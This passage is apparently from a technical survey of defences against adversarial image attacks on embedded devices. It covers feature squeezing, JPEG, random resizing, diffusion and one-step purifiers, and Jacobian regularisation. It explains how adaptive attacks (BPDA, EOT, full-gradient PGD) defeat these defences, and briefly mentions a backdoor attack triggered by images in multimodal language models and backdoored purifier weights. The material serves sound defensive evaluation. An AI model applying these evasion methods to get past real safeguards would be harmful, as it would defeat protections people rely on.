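A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in a small window around it. In a 2 × 2 window containing 100, 101, 103 and 180, the two middle values are 101 and 103, and Xu and colleagues' filter takes the larger. The 180 has no influence, so the filter works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. But if the attacker raises all four values by 8, the median also rises by 8, so the filter does not remove a perturbation that varies slowly across the image.

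The 2 × 2 filter needs a few comparisons per value and a copy of the previous row, which is 288 bytes for a colour image 96 pixels wide. Its main drawback is that it lowers accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a 3 × 3 filter reduced a MobileNet's accuracy from 69.7% to 62.1%.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora, 2024) presents blurring, noise reduction and image compression as promising countermeasures to FGSM, PGD and C&W. But a weighted average has a simple, exact gradient, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as another layer of the network when computing the attack.

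Non-local means averages each small patch of the image with similar patches from a larger search area, which reduces noise but keeps edges. One of Xu and colleagues' settings compares 3 × 3 patches across an 11 × 11 area. A plain implementation makes about 1,100 comparisons per pixel value, or 30 million for a 96 × 96 colour image, which is as much arithmetic as some small networks need for a whole inference. Faster versions exist, but the method is still poorly suited to microcontrollers.

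Xu and colleagues attacked a large CIFAR-10 network with eleven attacks, using 100 images for each, and then filtered the adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of images the network classified correctly. The L0 version of C&W tries to change as few pixels as possible.

| Filter | No attack | FGSM | BIM | C&W, L2 | C&W, L0 | Average of 11 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
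| 5-bit colour | 94.6 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 0 | 21 |
| 4-bit colour | 93.1 | 21 | 29 | 84 | 7 | 45 |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.3 | 38 | 56 | 87 | 88 | 77 |
| Non-local means | 91.2 | 27 | 46 | 84 | 11 | 53 |

Adversarial examples from the oldest and simplest attacks, FGSM and BIM, survived filtering best, although these attacks changed pixel values by only about 4/255 and 2/255. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations than the other attacks. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the L∞ version of C&W made larger changes than BIM by both the L∞ and L2 measures, but 4-bit colour restored the correct label on about 70% of its examples, against 29% for BIM. The C&W attacks also targeted one particular wrong class, while FGSM and BIM could produce any wrong class, and targeted examples may be more fragile.

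### JPEG compression

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result to an integer. Decoding multiplies the integer by the same number and adds the patterns back together. The table generally has larger numbers for finer patterns, so fine detail loses the most precision.

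JPEG in effect applies bit-depth reduction to patterns rather than pixels. It divides the strength of each pattern in a block by a step size and rounds the result. At quality 50 out of 100, the standard table for brightness sets the step at 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest. If a checkerboard alternating between +4 and −4 is added to a plain grey block, its strength in the finest pattern is about 26, and 26/99 rounds to zero, so the checkerboard disappears. Raising the whole block by 4 instead adds 32 to the flat pattern, which is exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives intact. An attacker can therefore get round JPEG compression by using coarser patterns.

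A device that uses JPEG only as a defence can skip the stage that packs the numbers into a small file. The remaining stages take about a million arithmetic operations for a 96 × 96 colour image and need a buffer of eight rows, or 2,304 bytes. The protection is modest even against an attacker who does not know about the defence. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which JPEG at quality 10, a very low setting, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how much JPEG reduced accuracy on clean images.

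### Random resizing and noise

A fixed filter always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker can account for it when designing a perturbation. Xie and colleagues proposed a random transformation instead, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes. For a model that takes 299 × 299 images, the transformation resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image.

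The larger input has 23% more pixels, so a convolutional network needs about 23% more multiplications and about 23% more RAM for its intermediate results. If a microcontroller's RAM is nearly full, the developer may have to shrink the model.

Adding random noise to each pixel takes less computation, since it needs only one random number and one addition per value. But in the linear model described earlier, noise typically shifts the score by less than a fiftieth as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Noise can therefore only restore the correct classification of images very close to the decision boundary, and it can just as easily push clean images across it.

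### Feature squeezing as a detector

Xu and colleagues call these filters "squeezers" because they merge many possible images into one, and advise against relying on a single squeezer as a defence. For example, an attacker facing a 1-bit filter could submit an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but the filter would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted.

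Their main proposal is to use the squeezers to detect attacks. The device runs the model on the original image and again on the squeezed one, and adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the original image and q₁ to qₙ are those for the squeezed image. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the model is completely certain of a different class for each image. If the model gives "truck" 90% and "cat" 10% on the original, but 20% and 80% on the squeezed copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. The developer needs only clean images to set the alarm threshold, which is the score that about 5% of them exceed.

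The best CIFAR-10 detector combined 5-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.14. It flagged 84.5% of successful adversarial examples and 4.9% of clean images. On ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 85.9% and 8.3%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. The CIFAR-10 detector caught at least 98% of the L2 and L∞ C&W examples, but only 55% of the BIM and 21% of the FGSM examples.

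Each squeezed copy needs another inference, so a detector with three squeezers runs the model four times per frame. On the *Edge Impulse* paper's boards, four runs of the person detector would take 2.6 to 8.8 seconds, plus the time for the filters. The device must also keep the original image in memory until it has made the last squeezed copy. A 96 × 96 colour image takes 27 KB. A detector with a single median filter would need only two runs, which would halve the inference time, and on CIFAR-10 it caught almost as many examples (83.6%).

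False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At one frame per second, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% produces more than 4,200 false alarms a day. When Xu and colleagues raised the threshold until only 1.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images triggered it, detection fell to 61.9%, and the detector would still raise about 1,100 false alarms a day.

### Feature squeezing on int-8 models

Costa and Pinto filtered the inputs to their int-8 models with bit-depth reduction and smoothing, without the detector. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before and after they added the filter. They generated the DeepFool, C&W and AutoAttack examples on the float-32 models and ran the other attacks directly on the int-8 models. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA had already failed on Visual Wake Words without a defence, so Costa and Pinto did not test the filter against them on that dataset.

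| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 → 83.0 | 91.0 → 96.6 | 97.0 → 96.9 |
| DeepFool | 78.4 → 81.1 | 69.9 → 96.9 | 40.6 → 63.5 |
| C&W, L∞ | 5.6 → 71.4 | 3.3 → 93.7 | 3.3 → 15.2 |
| AutoAttack | 9.8 → 70.6 | 2.2 → 95.3 | 9.5 → 14.4 |
| Square Attack, L2 | 67.8 → 73.8 | 64.6 → 94.0 | 65.2 → 68.8 |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 82.3 → 80.4 | 86.0 → 95.8 | 78.7 → 82.4 |
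| Boundary Attack | 6.5 → 82.5 | – | 1.0 → 75.5 |
| GeoDA | 13.0 → 75.0 | – | 4.5 → 50.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and recovered most of the accuracy lost to AutoAttack and C&W. The apparently better results on Visual Wake Words need caution, because clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher with the filter. Blurring images should not cause such a rise, and Costa and Pinto do not explain it. The two clean figures may come from different test images.

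The filter did little against AutoAttack and C&W on the coffee images. AutoAttack's budget there was 0.009, or 2.3/255, more than twice its budget on the other two tasks. Costa and Pinto conclude that feature squeezing removes small perturbations but is insufficient against larger ones. Even the larger budget is less than a third of the 8/255 that most studies use, so these results are very weak evidence of how the filter would perform at that level.

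The larger change per pixel is a more likely cause of the weak coffee results than the paper's explanation, which is that attacks on bigger images change more pixels and also distort each pixel's neighbours. A filter's success depends on the share of pixels changed, not the total, and AutoAttack changed about 91% of the values in the coffee images and 99% in the CIFAR-10 images. The filters also had different window sizes, 2 for the coffee images, which were about 224 pixels wide, and 6 for the Visual Wake Words images, which were 96 pixels wide.

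The most important limitation is that Costa and Pinto made all the adversarial examples against models without the filter. They did not run an adaptive attack, which would target the filter and model together, because, they say, preprocessing is known to mask gradients and give a false sense of security. But that is a reason to run one. The table therefore shows how the filter performs against an attacker who does not know about it.

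They did not time the filter on a device either. They judge that only Cortex-M chips with a signal-processing or floating-point unit can handle it, mainly because of the smoothing.

### How attackers adapt

The two standard techniques for attacking a transformation come from *Obfuscated Gradients*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined defences from a leading 2018 conference.

The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient. A cleaning step is supposed to leave an image looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that its slope is 1. In practice the attacker filters the current image, computes the model's gradient at the filtered version, and uses this gradient to change the unfiltered one:

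∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

With the 3-bit filter, a pixel of 98 rounds up to 109, and small changes to it do not affect the output, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA's approximate gradient still indicates that a darker pixel would help the attack. The attacker lowers the value step by step, and at 91 the output drops to 73. The attacker keeps the real filter in the forward pass to see which changes survive it. Athalye and colleagues report that leaving the filter out of the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker or stops it working. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter less over many steps.

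The second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. A perturbation that fools the model for one random resizing may fail for the next. The attacker therefore applies k random versions of the transformation, t₁ to tₖ, at every step and averages the gradients:

(1/k) · ( ∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)) )

An attacker can average the gradients from several randomly transformed versions of an image to look for changes that work on most of them. The attacker needs to know only how the device draws its random numbers, not which ones it will draw. Using ten versions per step makes the attack ten times slower, which matters little on a desktop computer.

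Guo and colleagues tested cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two more elaborate transformations on ImageNet, and reported that the strongest kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues later used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping, and both together against the other two. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every attack produced the wrong label the attackers had chosen.

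Xie and colleagues reported 32.8% accuracy for random resizing under their strongest attack and called an attack on the full set of random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues then used expectation over transformation (EOT) to reduce accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations of at most 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

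A transformation can undermine another defence. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, while a model adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model had learned to resist only weak attacks.

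The feature-squeezing detector is harder to evade, since the attacker must cause a wrong label and also keep the detector's score below the threshold. Warren He and colleagues added a penalty for a high score to the C&W attack. When Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their MNIST detector, it succeeded on 68% of images, but the changes were so large that many of the images looked suspicious. When they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on only 1%.

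That 1% probably overstates the detector's strength. Xu and colleagues generated the perturbations first and then cut them down to the limit, whereas a serious attacker would search within the limit from the start. The attack also predates BPDA and had no gradient for the 1-bit filter, so it relied on random restarts to find a perturbation that survived the rounding. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that standard attacks with stronger settings readily evaded the joint detector with little visible distortion.

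Xu and colleagues also randomly varied the 1-bit filter's cutoff around 0.5. With no limit on how much the attacker could change the image, this reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once raised it to 46.5%. This is a small-scale version of EOT, and using more cutoffs would probably have raised the success rate further.

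### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression and BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations, on four ImageNet-style classifiers. Adaptive versions of PGD and AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 reduced robust accuracy to near zero on all four. The paper proposes a rival defence, which creates an incentive to show the older ones failing, but the results match those Athalye and colleagues obtained in 2018 with older models and different code.

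In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to embedded vision. They studied a system that runs a small model, MobileNetV3-Small, on the device and sends images to a larger model in the cloud when the small model's confidence is low. The device measures confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The attack uses PGD with a budget of 8/255 to shrink this gap, which floods the cloud service with unnecessary work. Without a defence, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

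Gu and colleagues put twelve preprocessing defences that needed no training in front of the small model, and attacked them with and without knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attacks, which used BPDA and EOT, defeated the defences. The attack only has to make the small model unsure, which is easier than changing its answer, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the defences prevent wrong labels. The perturbations also caused some wrong labels. In a separate test, they lowered the cloud model's accuracy on 999 images from 90.6% to 82.4%. Filters also suit such a system poorly, because blurring may lower the small model's confidence and send more clean images to the cloud.

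Input transformations show similar limits in much larger systems. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses adversarial images to trigger a hidden behaviour in models that handle both text and images. Input transformations blocked some of the images but made the models less useful on normal inputs, and the attack largely succeeded once the attacker accounted for the same transformation when optimising the images.

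### What is left against attackers who do not adapt

A filter can still stop an attacker who downloads a public model, computes perturbations on it and tries them on a product. Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 results are a fair guide to this case at perturbation budgets of around 1/255. For a device with no other defence, 4-bit colour is a reasonable first choice because it uses almost no time or memory and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. A small median filter stops more attacks but causes more mistakes on ordinary images. Developers could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by training the model on filtered images.

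This group of attackers is smaller than it sounds, because some ready-made attacks already account for transformations. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, describes DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation so that the adversarial examples work on more models. This is nearly the same operation as Xie and colleagues' defence, so an attacker who uses DIM has partly adapted to random resizing, even without knowing that the device uses it.

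Transferred adversarial examples often fail. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), DIM examples computed on one ImageNet model fooled a model defended by random resizing and padding only 8.0% of the time. The resizing may contribute little to this, since the same examples fooled an adversarially trained model without resizing and padding only 9.4% of the time.

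An attacker who can query the device doesn't need to know about the filter. The Boundary Attack and Square Attack evaluate each attempt using the device's output, which already includes the filter's effect. A surrogate trained on the device's labels, as in Huckelberry and colleagues' attack, also captures this effect because it approximates the filter and the model together. Costa and Pinto could have tested this by running their direct attacks with the filter in place.

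Query attacks make many failed attempts before they succeed, which gives the detector more chances to flag them. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of the adversarial examples that had failed to fool the model, more than four times its rate on clean images. If it flags failed queries at a similar rate, an attacker who needs a thousand of them would set off about 200 alarms. A device that counts alarms over several minutes could detect the burst, even though a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

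## Learned denoisers and generative purification

A median filter applies the same operation to every image. A neural network trained on clean images can in principle do better, because it learns which patterns real photographs contain and can replace those that do not fit. Such a network, often called a purifier, sits between the camera and the classifier. The developer does not have to retrain the classifier or see its weights, which suits a product built around a bought-in model. However, the device also has to run the purifier, which may be much larger than the classifier.

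### Autoencoders and PixelDefend

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. If it has only learned to rebuild clean images, it should remove much of the perturbation. MagNet, an early defence of this kind, picks one of several autoencoders at random for each image. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) reports that MagNet and Defense-GAN, which rebuilds images with a generator network, usually do worse than adversarial training when the attacker knows the defence.

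As with Gaussian blur, an attacker can treat an autoencoder as extra layers of the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, put a modern autoencoder in front of a network that detects eyeglasses in portraits. Accuracy was 99.4% on clean images and 0% under an adaptive attack with a budget of 16/255. Their autoencoder differed from MagNet's but had the same weakness.

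PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The defence works through the image in order and replaces each value with the most likely one close to the original. Because each prediction depends on pixels already cleaned, a simple implementation runs the network once per pixel, which means 1,024 times for a 32 × 32 image and 9,216 times for a 96 × 96 one.

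Costa and Pinto could run PixelDefend only on CIFAR-10, because the network's size grows with the image. Their version had more than 2 million weights, which they judged too many for Cortex-M chips. Even at 8 bits each, the weights would take up about 20 times as much storage as the MLPerf Tiny classifier. With PixelDefend, the int-8 model classified 55.2% of AutoAttack examples correctly, up from 9.8%. The feature-squeezing filter, which needs far fewer resources, had reached 70.6%, but PixelDefend did slightly better on clean images, with 84.9% against 83.0%.

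None of these attacks was adapted to PixelDefend. Nie and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 95% on clean images and 9% under an adaptive attack at 8/255.

### Super-resolution

A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one by adding detail typical of natural photographs. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using such a network to overwrite perturbations, and found that three networks protected a classifier about equally well. One of them, EDSR, has 42 million weights.

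In *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge*, Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) asked whether very small networks would do as well. Their SESR networks are large during training but small on the device. Each training block widens the data to many channels and narrows it again with no non-linear step in between, so the developer can multiply the block's layers together into a single small layer.

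The defence compresses each image with JPEG, removes noise with a wavelet filter and enlarges the image from 299 × 299 to 598 × 598. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on three ImageNet classifiers with four attacks at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that MobileNet-V2, the smallest classifier, labelled correctly. APGD is the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, and DI²-FGSM is the DIM attack described earlier. Nearest neighbour enlarges the image by repeating pixels.

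| Enlargement | Weights | Multiply-adds (billions) | FGSM | PGD | APGD | DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 3.4 | 6.0 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | – | – | 10.1 | 15.9 | 21.1 | 6.5 |
| EDSR | 42 million | 3,400 | 17.0 | 32.5 | 40.3 | 13.1 |
| EDSR-base | 1.19 million | 106 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 13.1 |
| SESR-XL | 113,300 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 33.7 | 42.4 | 13.5 |
| FSRCNN | 24,336 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 13.7 |
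| SESR-M5 | 17,520 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 34.8 | 43.3 | 13.9 |
| SESR-M3 | 12,912 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 13.9 |
| SESR-M2 | 10,608 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 43.8 | 13.8 |

SESR-M2, the smallest network, protected MobileNet-V2 slightly better than EDSR, which needs about 3,600 times as much arithmetic. Under PGD, ResNet-50 scored 49.7% with SESR-M2 and 46.4% with EDSR, while Inception-V3 scored about 69.5% with either. EDSR produces more accurate enlargements, so the protection does not seem to come from image quality. A more accurate network may also preserve more of the perturbation.

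On Inception-V3, even nearest-neighbour enlargement reached 69.2% under PGD, so JPEG, the wavelet filter and plain enlargement accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect. The super-resolution network contributed much more on MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50.

None of the attacks was adaptive. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the setting "gray-box", meaning that the attacker knows the classifier completely but nothing about the defence. Some of the attacks also look weak. APGD left the undefended MobileNet-V2 with 30.8% accuracy, while DI²-FGSM brought it almost to zero with the same budget. Against DI²-FGSM, the defended model's accuracy was only about 14%. The test set contained only images that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, so accuracy on ordinary images would be lower still. The paper does not report how the defence affects accuracy on clean images.

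The speed figures are estimates from Arm's software tool for the Ethos-U55, a small accelerator that works alongside a microcontroller, not measurements on a chip. SESR-M2 would take 20 milliseconds and the enlarged MobileNet-V2 another 46, giving 15 frames per second. With FSRCNN in place of SESR-M2, the rate would be 5.3 frames per second. These estimates exclude the time taken by JPEG and the wavelet filter.

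The comparison also leaves out the undefended classifier. MobileNet-V2 needs about 0.3 billion multiply-adds for its usual 224 × 224 input, but 2.1 billion for the enlarged image. With SESR-M2 added, the defended system does about ten times as much arithmetic as the undefended classifier.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Each of SESR-M2's inner layers produces 16 values per pixel, which take up 1.4 MB for a 299 × 299 image at 8 bits and 147 KB for a 96 × 96 image. At the smaller size, the network needs about 98 million multiply-adds, which would take the plain microcontroller in the earlier table roughly 0.8 seconds. It would then have to run a classifier on four times as many pixels as usual.

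A purifier can also carry an attack itself. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) describes super-resolution networks trained to produce images that look good but make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. The attack is in the weights, so the attacker does not have to alter the input. A developer who downloads a purifier therefore has to trust its source.

### Diffusion purification

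A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie and colleagues' defence, DiffPure, starts from the incoming image instead and adds only a limited amount of noise:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · z

Here xₐ is the incoming image, z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and t\* is the noise level, between 0 and 1. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises, so the image fades and the noise grows. The model then removes the noise in steps of 0.001, which takes 100 passes through the network at t\* = 0.1.

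With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t\* = 0.1. This multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large and masks the perturbation at any single pixel. Large shapes remain because they extend over many pixels, and the model regenerates the fine detail.

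If t\* is too low, part of the perturbation survives, and if it is too high, the model may restore a different object. Nie and colleagues prove that noisy clean images and noisy adversarial ones become statistically more alike as t\* rises. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this bound loosens as t\* rises. On CIFAR-10, raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% under one adaptive attack, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best t\* depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know in advance.

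DiffPure restored nearly all the accuracy lost to attacks computed on the classifier alone. AutoAttack at 8/255 cut the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0%, but with DiffPure the model classified 89.6% of the same images correctly, about as many as without an attack. Under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, accuracy was 70.6% with DiffPure and 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding accuracies were 40.9% and 37.9%.

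When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They argue that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it may also have made the attack weaker. If so, a better attack would bring the 70.6% figure much closer to 39.9%.

### How later attacks lowered the figures

A proper attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step. The usual way of computing it stores the intermediate results of all 100 passes, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores very little because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, but small numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate.

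*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showed that the adjoint method tends to overstate robustness, and proposed computing the gradient through a simpler stand-in for the denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) found that applying the adjoint method at each step, instead of once for the whole process, produced stronger adversarial examples.

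According to *ADBM* (2024), even the corrected tests had gaps. The stand-in process still did not give the full gradient. Another group computed the full gradient by storing only some results and recalculating the rest, but used too few attack steps or too few random samples. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) still refers to the stand-in as the suggested remedy.

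*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the measured robustness of a diffusion-purified model depends on the gradient used in the attack. The model kept 69% accuracy against an attack with approximate gradients. The researchers then computed the gradient through the entire defence and ran 100 steps of PGD, using only images the model had originally classified correctly. Of these images, 14.1% were never misclassified during the attack.

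That is a worst-case figure, because a randomised defence may misclassify an image on one attempt and get it right on the next. Average accuracy was higher, at 19.9% of all images, including those the model got wrong without an attack. The worst-case figure still matters for a camera that processes many frames a minute, since each frame gives the attacker another chance. The attack took two days on two A100 data-centre processors, which is expensive but feasible for a determined attacker.

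*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute exact gradients within limited memory, which makes full-gradient tests more practical. It concludes that purifiers with random steps are particularly vulnerable to attacks that use accurate gradients.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used exact gradients to attack purifiers that clean web pages for AI agents. Running the attack for longer, with one restart, lowered accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. The researchers also raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn a whole page almost uniformly grey. The agents still chose correctly 30% and 35% of the time, so unless guessing does that well, the attack failed to find some adversarial examples. The check used only ten pages, so these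 percentages are rough.

### One-step purifiers

Khalili and colleagues designed LightPure for cars, drones and robots. It adds noise to the image once and removes it in a single pass through a generator network. In training, the generator starts from an image with two rounds of noise. When Khalili and colleagues used only one round, the network learned to copy its input, including the perturbation, and robustness fell by more than half.

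On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor and 8 GB of memory, LightPure took about 200 milliseconds per image. DiffPure took about ten times as long, even with 10 to 30 steps instead of the original 100. LightPure lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on traffic signs.

Khalili and colleagues attacked with full gradients, which they averaged over 20 random draws in their main tests. Mean accuracy was above 80% when they computed the attack on a different classifier and purifier, but lower when the attacker had the real ones, especially on CIFAR-10. They consider full access unrealistic because it requires physical access to the device, but an attacker can buy a mass-market device. Purifying in a single pass also removes the memory problem that made DiffPure hard to attack.

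Distillation also cuts the number of steps, by training a fast network to reproduce the result of a slow one. *DBLP* (2025) trains a network to go almost directly from a noisy image to a clean one. The network works on a compressed version of the image, so the device must also run an encoder and a decoder. The training images include adversarial perturbations, so the purifier may work less well against kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

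### Network passes and hardware

An undefended classifier runs once per frame. The table shows how many extra passes each purifier needs. The hardware column is an estimate based on the sizes and timings above.

| Purifier | Extra passes per frame | Weights | Smallest plausible hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small autoencoder, as in MagNet | 1 | varies | microcontroller |
| SESR-M2 | 1 | 10,608 | microcontroller with an accelerator |
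| PixelDefend, 32 × 32 image | 1,024 | over 2 million | Linux board, for occasional images |
| LightPure | 1 | 45.6 million | Jetson-class module, about 5 frames per second |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 35.7 million | Jetson-class module, several seconds per frame |

Running a purifier can take far longer than running the classifier. LightPure has 53 times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protected. On the Jetson, adding a purifier made processing 4 to more than 50 times slower, depending on the method.

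Converting LightPure to int8 would shrink its weights from 174 MB to about 46 MB. That is still nearly three times the flash memory of the largest chip in the earlier table. A Linux board with 64 MB of memory could hold the weights, but would have little room left for the image, the classifier and the operating system.

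## Penalising the model's sensitivity during training

Unlike a purifier, which adds computation to every frame, sensitivity regularisation adds it only during training, so it does not make the finished model any harder to run on a small microcontroller. Some penalties measure how sharply the model responds to small changes in each training image. Others limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, whatever the image.

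### Two measures of sensitivity

Let f(x) be the list of class scores for an image x, and δ a small perturbation. Close to x, the network behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry shows how fast one class score rises as one pixel value rises. For CIFAR-10 the table has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If every entry is small, a small δ cannot move the scores far, so the Jacobian penalty adds the sum of the squared entries to the loss L, multiplied by a strength λ:

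L + λ‖J‖²

The input-gradient penalty measures the slope of the loss instead. A perturbation changes the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ. Within an L∞ budget, the worst δ is the FGSM step, which adds ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Training then minimises

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₁

or a version with the norm squared. For an L2 budget, the L2 norm replaces the sum of absolute slopes. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used an input-gradient penalty as a defence and found that it resisted adversarial examples transferred from other models.

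The two measures are related by ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient can therefore be small because J is small, or merely because the model is almost certain of the correct class.

A model with two inputs and two classes shows the difference. Its scores are 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, so J contains 2, −1, −1 and 2, and ‖J‖² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The input (1, 0) belongs to the first class and gets scores of 2 and −1. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the weights by the same factor.

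| Weights | ‖J‖² | Probability of correct class | ‖∇ₓL‖₁ | Smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2.5 | 81.8% | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Original | 10 | 95.3% | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 40 | 99.8% | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Halving the weights cuts ‖J‖² to a quarter but nearly doubles the loss gradient, while doubling them quadruples ‖J‖² and shrinks the loss gradient. Neither change affects the model's decisions or the size of the perturbation needed to alter them. That size depends on the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's slope, and scaling the weights changes both by the same factor (3/6, 1.5/3 and 6/12 are all 0.5). A penalty therefore improves robustness only if training reduces the slope while keeping the gap large.

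### Estimating the Jacobian from one random direction

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, which is affordable for 10 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate ‖J‖² from a single pass. They draw a random list v of length 1 with one number per class, combine the scores into the single number v·f(x), and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes C, equals ‖J‖² on average:

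‖J‖² = C · average of ‖vJ‖²

In the two-input model, v = (0.6, 0.8) gives vJ = (0.4, 1.0) and an estimate of 2 × 1.16 = 2.32. With v = (0.6, −0.8), the estimate is 17.68. Both are far from the exact value of 10, but they average to it. Training averages over a batch of images, each with its own random v, so most of the error cancels. With batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between using one random direction and the exact calculation. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had used the same shortcut to improve ordinary accuracy.

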